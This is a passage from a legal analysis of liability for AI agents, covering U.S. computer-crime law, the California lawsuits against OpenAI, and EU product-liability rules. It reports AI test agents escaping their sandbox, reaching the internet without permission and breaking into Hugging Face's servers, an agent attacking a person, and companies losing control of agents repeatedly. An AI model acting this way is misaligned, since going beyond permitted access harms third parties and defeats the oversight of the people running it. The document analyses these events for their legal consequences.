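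The second route depends on what OpenAI's employees knew. If an engineer looked at the logs on 11 July, saw agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers and let them continue over the weekend, OpenAI would have a serious problem under section 502 from that moment, with or without AB 316. If nobody looked, LASST has to rely on wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court's usual definition, from a 2011 patent case, requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to set up a monitor is not enough if nobody suspected what it would show.

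The events before July are more useful to LASST. OpenAI's staff had noticed forbidden internet access in May and let a test continue after a security alert in June. If one of them realised that agents were entering strangers' computers, and the company kept running the same kind of test, LASST could argue that it knowingly caused the next entry. The argument is harder to make if several employees each knew only part of this. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, but other courts have been reluctant to follow it, especially where a crime requires intent.

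LASST might also argue that a company can know a break-in will happen without knowing who the victim will be. Suppose it runs 10,000 agents and knows that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into somebody's system. If the chances are independent, at least one break-in is more than 99.99 per cent likely. The same reasoning came up with the operator who sends ten munitions over a busy road. Courts are wary of it because a builder who puts up enough skyscrapers also knows that some worker will probably die, and nobody calls that a knowing killing. But the builder has usually taken the precautions that the trade expects, and the worker has agreed to be there.

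### Federal law, and the student who crashed the internet

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its most relevant provisions combine different states of mind:

| What the Act prohibits | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer | Intentional access, without authorisation or beyond it | None required |
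| Damaging a computer by sending a program or command | Knowing transmission; no access required | Intentional damage |
| Damaging a computer recklessly | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None required |

Under the third row, a prosecutor would first have to prove that OpenAI intended the access, because recklessness there applies only to the damage. An employer who even recklessly allows agents to escape has not done what this provision describes. Section 502 is slightly easier to satisfy than the federal Act because it requires knowledge, and a person can know that something will happen without intending it.

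*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows how the division works. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers, to show how poor their security was. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would make their machines falsely report one, so he programmed it to install another copy one time in seven regardless. He badly underestimated how often each computer would be checked. Copies piled up, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped working properly. Dealing with the program cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

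Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the law at the time required the prosecution to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

This helps a plaintiff against OpenAI because the defendant need not have expected any of the damage or chosen the victims. Morris had no list of the computers his program would reach. But he wrote the program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI told its agents to attack a specified target inside its own exercise. The case would be close to Morris's if OpenAI had told the agents to break into whatever they found on the internet and they had then crashed Hugging Face by mistake.

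In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner alleged that Porsche had sent cars a faulty software update by satellite, which made their communication systems restart over and over. A federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a claim under the Act, so a company can face such a claim over a routine technical operation that it never meant to be harmful. The precedent is limited because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. More importantly, Porsche had decided to send that update to those cars, whereas no one at OpenAI decided to send a malicious dataset to Hugging Face.

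The federal Act allows civil claims, but not claims "for the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. If Hugging Face sued under the Act, OpenAI would probably rely on that exclusion and argue that the complaint was really about a badly built testing system. Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI was running the agents, not just supplying them.

An English prosecutor would look for the same employee as an American one, somebody who knew that the agents had got out. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to secure access to programs or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. As in *Morris*, the intent need not be aimed at any particular computer. Section 3 also covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must still know that their act is unauthorised.

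### Was it reckless to run the tests?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November on different grounds. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. A court would have to decide whether one misleading statement to a million users counts as one violation or a million.

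The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the fullest statement of the view that OpenAI was reckless. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. It says OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

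The state's complaint also uses the word "knowingly", alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. That is much easier to prove than that OpenAI knew about the access to Hugging Face. A nuisance claim can rest on careless conduct, so the state may have avoided the difficulty that LASST took on, at least on these grounds.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, which leaves the degree of fault open. OpenAI may have been reckless if it saw the signs and ignored them, but was at most careless if it missed them. The published evidence suggests some of both, with the June decision closer to ignoring the signs and the attack itself closer to missing them.

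The opposite view is that no person did anything these computer crime laws were written to punish. OpenAI switched off the filters to get an accurate measurement. It had told the agents to stay on their targets and had rebuilt the server after the earlier trouble. Nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that other big AI companies have faced similar challenges and that the state was singling OpenAI out (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*).

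Having the same problem as other companies is a poor defence, and those companies are now being sued too. On 12 November four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, brought an unfair competition suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists Whitmer among the lawyers and alleges that the companies know they have no reliable method of controlling their systems. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has itself warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Anthropic's own four intrusions would be even harder to fit under section 502, because it believed its models had no internet connection.

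The two views are compatible. Switching off the filters was reasonable for a test of hacking ability. It was much harder to justify relying on a sandbox that agents had already left, when no one was watching closely enough to notice for days, and a jury could fairly call that reckless. But recklessness alone would not satisfy section 502 or the access provisions of the federal Act. On the public evidence, LASST's claim under section 502 is weak, while its unfairness claim and the state's suit have better prospects.

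Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff in a negligence suit, and AB 316 would help its case a little. But California courts often refuse to recognise a duty of care where the loss is purely financial, so Hugging Face would have to persuade the court that an intrusion into its servers, with the cost of cleaning them up, was more than a financial loss.

OpenAI holds the evidence that could change this assessment, including the alerts, the staff's messages in May and June, and any record of who decided to restart the tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted documents. If either suit gets past the early motions, the plaintiffs can demand these records and question the staff under oath, which METR's investigators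 had no power to do.

The defence that nobody knew will also get weaker each time it is used. An OpenAI manager who approves a similar test in 2027 will have read about Hugging Face and the 80 other losses of control. That still might not count as knowing that a particular test would end in a break-in. But if an alert arrived and the manager let the test continue, it would be hard to argue that the next intrusion was unknowing.

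## The European Union's product liability rules

A person injured by a defective product in the European Union doesn't have to prove carelessness or knowledge. Plaintiffs usually still do under California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming their AI. The EU's strict liability has long applied to products such as kettles and cars. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) now clearly extends it to software, including AI systems, and makes defects easier to prove. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

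The directive covers products first sold or used in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", which would have excluded products first sold that day. In May 2026, the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union changed this to "after 8 December". The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

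### Software and the meaning of "defective"

Article 4(1) lists software as a product. According to the directive's preamble, which guides judges but does not bind them, this applies whether the software runs on a device or on a company's servers. A company counts as the manufacturer of an AI system if it develops the system or sells somebody else's under its own name. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. OpenClaw, which ran the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, might therefore fall outside the rules, but a company that built such software into a product it sold would be liable for the software's defects.

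Under article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. Judges look at what the general public is entitled to expect, so a manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe by listing every danger in the manual. They must also consider how the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm.

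Under the directive, a manufacturer's decision to sell a machine that could learn harmful behaviour is a reason to hold the manufacturer liable. This is close to the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about learning machines.

### A robot that learns a new movement

Suppose a family in Germany buys a household robot in January 2027. The robot tidies floors, tries out new movements and keeps the ones that finish the job faster. Its maker can send it software updates over the internet. One night in March the robot learns to clear toys with a fast sweep of its arm, and the next day it breaks the wrist of a four-year-old sitting among the toys. Nobody programmed the movement, and it never occurred in the maker's tests.

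If the maker had taken all reasonable precautions, it might well defeat a negligence claim, like the maker of the Law Commission's cleaning robot. Under article 10(1) of the directive, the family has to prove only the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. A hospital report proves the injury. If a parent saw the arm hit the child, the link is also fairly easy to prove. The defect is harder to prove because the maker has nearly all the information about how the robot works.

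Article 9 helps with this. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the hospital report and a parent's account, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The family's lawyers would probably ask for:

- the robot's activity logs and a copy of its software as it was on the day;
- the record of updates;
- the results of tests near people, especially children;
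- reports of similar movements in other homes.

The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It can also require the maker to present the material in an understandable form. The preamble mentions documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying its existing evidence. This probably does not extend to new experiments, such as replaying the accident 100 times with different toys on the floor, although a court might appoint an expert to run them under national law.

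The family can then rely on any of several presumptions:

| Article | What the family has to establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the injury | The defect |
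| 10(3) | The robot is defective, and defects of that kind typically cause such injuries | The causal link |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The first presumption gives companies a strong reason to search properly for their records. Tesla said it could not find the record of the Key Largo crash. Under this presumption, a manufacturer in that position would risk a finding that its car was defective.

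Article 10(2)(c) probably fits the robot best. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a tidying robot that hits a child hard enough to break a bone is not very different. The maker would reply that nothing malfunctioned because the arm moved exactly as the robot had learned to move it, but this reply is weak because the standard in article 7 is the safety people may expect, not the product's own software. But if the child may have run into an arm moving at a normal speed, the malfunction is no longer obvious.

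In that case the family would turn to article 10(4). It would argue that proof is excessively difficult, and the preamble mentions machine learning as a reason it might be. The family has to show that a defect is likely, for example with reports of the same sweep in two other homes, but it doesn't have to explain the robot's AI or how the AI makes proof harder. Under article 10(5) the maker can still rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps with a log showing that the child had pulled the arm.

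### Whether the maker could escape

The manufacturer's most natural defence is that the robot was safe when it left the factory and became dangerous later. Article 11(1)(c) generally allows this defence, but article 11(2) removes it if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. Under article 4(5), the ability to supply updates counts as control. The manufacturer could have sent this robot an update, so the defence fails.

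If the robot had no internet connection and the maker could not update it, the maker might again be able to use the defence. The family would then argue that the defect was the ability to learn dangerous movements, which the robot had from the start. This argument is persuasive, but the family's case would depend on how the court describes the defect.

The same difficulty affects the defence that nobody could have known about the risk, which article 11(2) does not restrict. Under article 11(1)(e), the maker has to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant, because the preamble sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible. The preamble also includes knowledge from the whole period in which the maker controls the product, so here the standard would include anything discovered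 up to March 2027.

The defence would probably fail. The defect is better described as the robot's ability to learn fast arm movements without any limit on force near people than as this particular sweep, because article 7 treats the ability to learn as part of what makes a product safe or unsafe. Nobody could have discovered the sweep before the robot learned it, but an engineer could have found the broader defect by letting test robots practise around dummies. The defence would have a better chance if the robot had a well-tested limit on force and got round it through a kind of flaw that no researcher had ever described.

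The family's country also matters, because article 18 lets member states restrict or remove this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. In Finland, the maker would have to pay even for an undiscoverable defect.

### Where the cause still matters

The shop in the refund example needed to know which of five causes was responsible before it could tell whom to blame, but the child's family doesn't need to establish most of this. The maker is liable if the robot was unsafe because of a faulty line of code, a badly worded instruction from the maker, its original training or something it learned at home. Even if a hacker triggered the sweep, article 13(1) prevents the court from reducing the maker's liability, as long as a defect such as poor security contributed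 to the harm.

Article 13(1) would also have required Tesla to pay all of the compensation in *Benavides v. Tesla*, instead of 33 per cent, if a court had found the car defective under these rules. The driver's share of the fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims, though Tesla could then have tried to recover some of the money from the driver. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Florida award.

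The cause matters again when companies divide the cost of compensation. If the robot's maker bought the learning software from another company and that software was defective, the family can claim the full amount from either company under articles 8 and 12. The one that pays can then seek to recover money from the other. Under article 11(1)(f), a software supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or the maker's instructions. Experts may have to examine the training data and the code to settle this, but the child can receive compensation before they finish.

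### The losses and victims left out

Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. The injured person need not have bought the product, so pedestrians such as Elaine Herzberg are included. Article 6 then limits the kinds of loss. If the robot's sweep had done more damage, the family's position would be:

| Loss | Can the family recover it? |
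|---|---|
| The child's medical costs, including treatment for medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| The child's pain | Only as far as national law allows |
| A broken television | Yes |
| The robot itself | No |
| A parent's laptop used only for work | No |
| Family photographs on a broken disk, with no backup | Yes |
| Work files on the same disk | No |
| A parent's money that the robot's shopping software spent by mistake | No, because it is purely financial |

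The exclusion in the last row covers many of the losses that AI agents are likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. The directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Article 15 prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract, but only for losses the directive covers.

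The rules would give Hugging Face almost no help because it is a company, its servers are professional property, and it keeps its data for business. OpenAI could also argue under article 11(1)(a) that it never put its research model on the EU market or into service there. A hobbyist with a private dataset on Hugging Face could have claimed compensation if OpenAI's agents had destroyed the dataset. But the known harm was mostly unauthorised access and copying, and the preamble treats leaks as a matter for data protection law. Shambaugh could not claim for damage to his reputation.

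### Member states are late

In about August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had put the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Seven more had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed a law, in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. In Austria, a public consultation closed on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

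A person normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late in writing the directive into national law, such as Austria, a family with the same robot might therefore have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The robot would still count as a product because it is a physical object, but the family might not get the new rights to disclosure and some of the presumptions.

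The national laws also differ from one another. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which could let claimants use article 10(4) more often. The directive does not expressly allow this, and the EU's courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

A court can order a company to disclose logs only if the company has them. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, will require logs for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for choosing job applicants or assessing credit, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. In the text adopted in 2024, articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to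 keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The 2024 text normally gives them up to 15 days, or ten after a death. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
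- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in at another company is not on the list, although it might qualify through the harm it causes.

Most of this does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amending law delayed the high-risk rules when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules that define a high-risk system have the same dates, so the reporting duty can hardly work before then. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. Only one has been published so far, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

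The family's accident in March 2027 would happen before either date. Even after those dates, the robot might not need logs under the AI Act, because the amendments moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act does not directly apply. Under the directive's preamble, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the logging that the law requires, but the AI Act does not yet require any for this robot. The family would have to rely on any logs the maker had kept for its own reasons, or argue that the lack of logs made proof excessively difficult. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since article 16 of the directive gives an injured person three years to sue.

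Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) cites Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, as saying that the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models since 2 August 2026. The Commission is looking into the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. But article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Both companies would probably say that they meant to test in a sandbox, and the Commission would have to decide whether an escape turns such a test into a real-world one.

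### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Companies, and people whose losses are purely financial, have to use other national laws, which usually require proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Claimants would still have had to prove carelessness, but the directive would have made this easier for high-risk systems. A court could have ordered the defendant to disclose evidence about such a system, and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. If the claimant proved carelessness and showed that the AI's output caused the damage, the court could also have presumed that the carelessness led to that output, provided this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if the link between the carelessness and the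 output was excessively difficult to prove.

The second presumption would have helped the shop that lost 9,900 dollars. Even if the shop proves that the company carelessly scored its agent on how quickly complaints closed, the company can reply that nobody knows whether the score led to this particular refund, since language models sometimes write wrong sums anyway. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed that it did, and the company would have had to show otherwise. Without the proposal, the shop depends on its own country's law. The shop might not have been able to get disclosure under the proposal, because paying refunds is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

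In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued about bringing the proposal back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so they do not compensate victims. The 2022 text would not have solved this problem either, because a victim such as Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI was careless. Van Sparrentak's proposal is better suited to the incidents of 2026, because they happened during tests.

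### Do the presumptions punish complexity?

Companies object that article 10(4) treats two equally safe products differently because one is harder to understand. Suppose a country's judges normally need to be 90 per cent sure before they find a defect. A hundred people sue over injuries, and the evidence in each case suggests a 60 per cent chance that the product was defective. All hundred lose if the product is simple, but if it is complicated enough to make proof excessively difficult, all hundred can win unless the maker rebuts the presumption, even though about 40 of the products were not defective. The legal blog Inside Privacy predicts that the directive will increase the number of claims, so the cost of such errors could be substantial. Manufacturers might pass it on to customers or keep useful products off the European market.

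The example is less unfair than it looks. With a simple product, experts can usually find out which 60 were defective, so courts seldom have to decide on a 60 per cent probability. With a complicated product they often do, and without the presumption the 60 people injured by defective products would get nothing. A judge who cannot tell the cases apart will get some wrong, either against the manufacturer or against the claimants. The directive puts the risk of error on the manufacturer, which chose the design and has the expert knowledge. Complexity alone does not trigger the presumption, because the claimant must still show that a defect is likely.

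The objection is strongest when the maker can't explain its product either, since no developer can fully explain why a large neural network made a particular choice. But the robot's maker could use its right to rebut without a complete explanation. It could rely on a log of the arm's speed, or on tests showing that a separate limit on force works whatever the robot has learned. A maker with neither has sold a machine that learns around children without a reliable way to check what it is doing, and it is hard to see why the child's family should bear the resulting loss.

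The rules can put a complicated product at a disadvantage even when it is safer than the simple one it replaces. If a learned braking system prevents ten deaths for every one it causes, its maker may have to pay for the one death, while the maker of an ordinary car pays nothing for the ten it failed to prevent. Article 7(3) protects the ordinary car's maker, because the existence of a better product does not alone make an older one defective. The maker of the safer system could buy insurance and add the cost to the price, but if the higher price put buyers off, the system would prevent fewer deaths.
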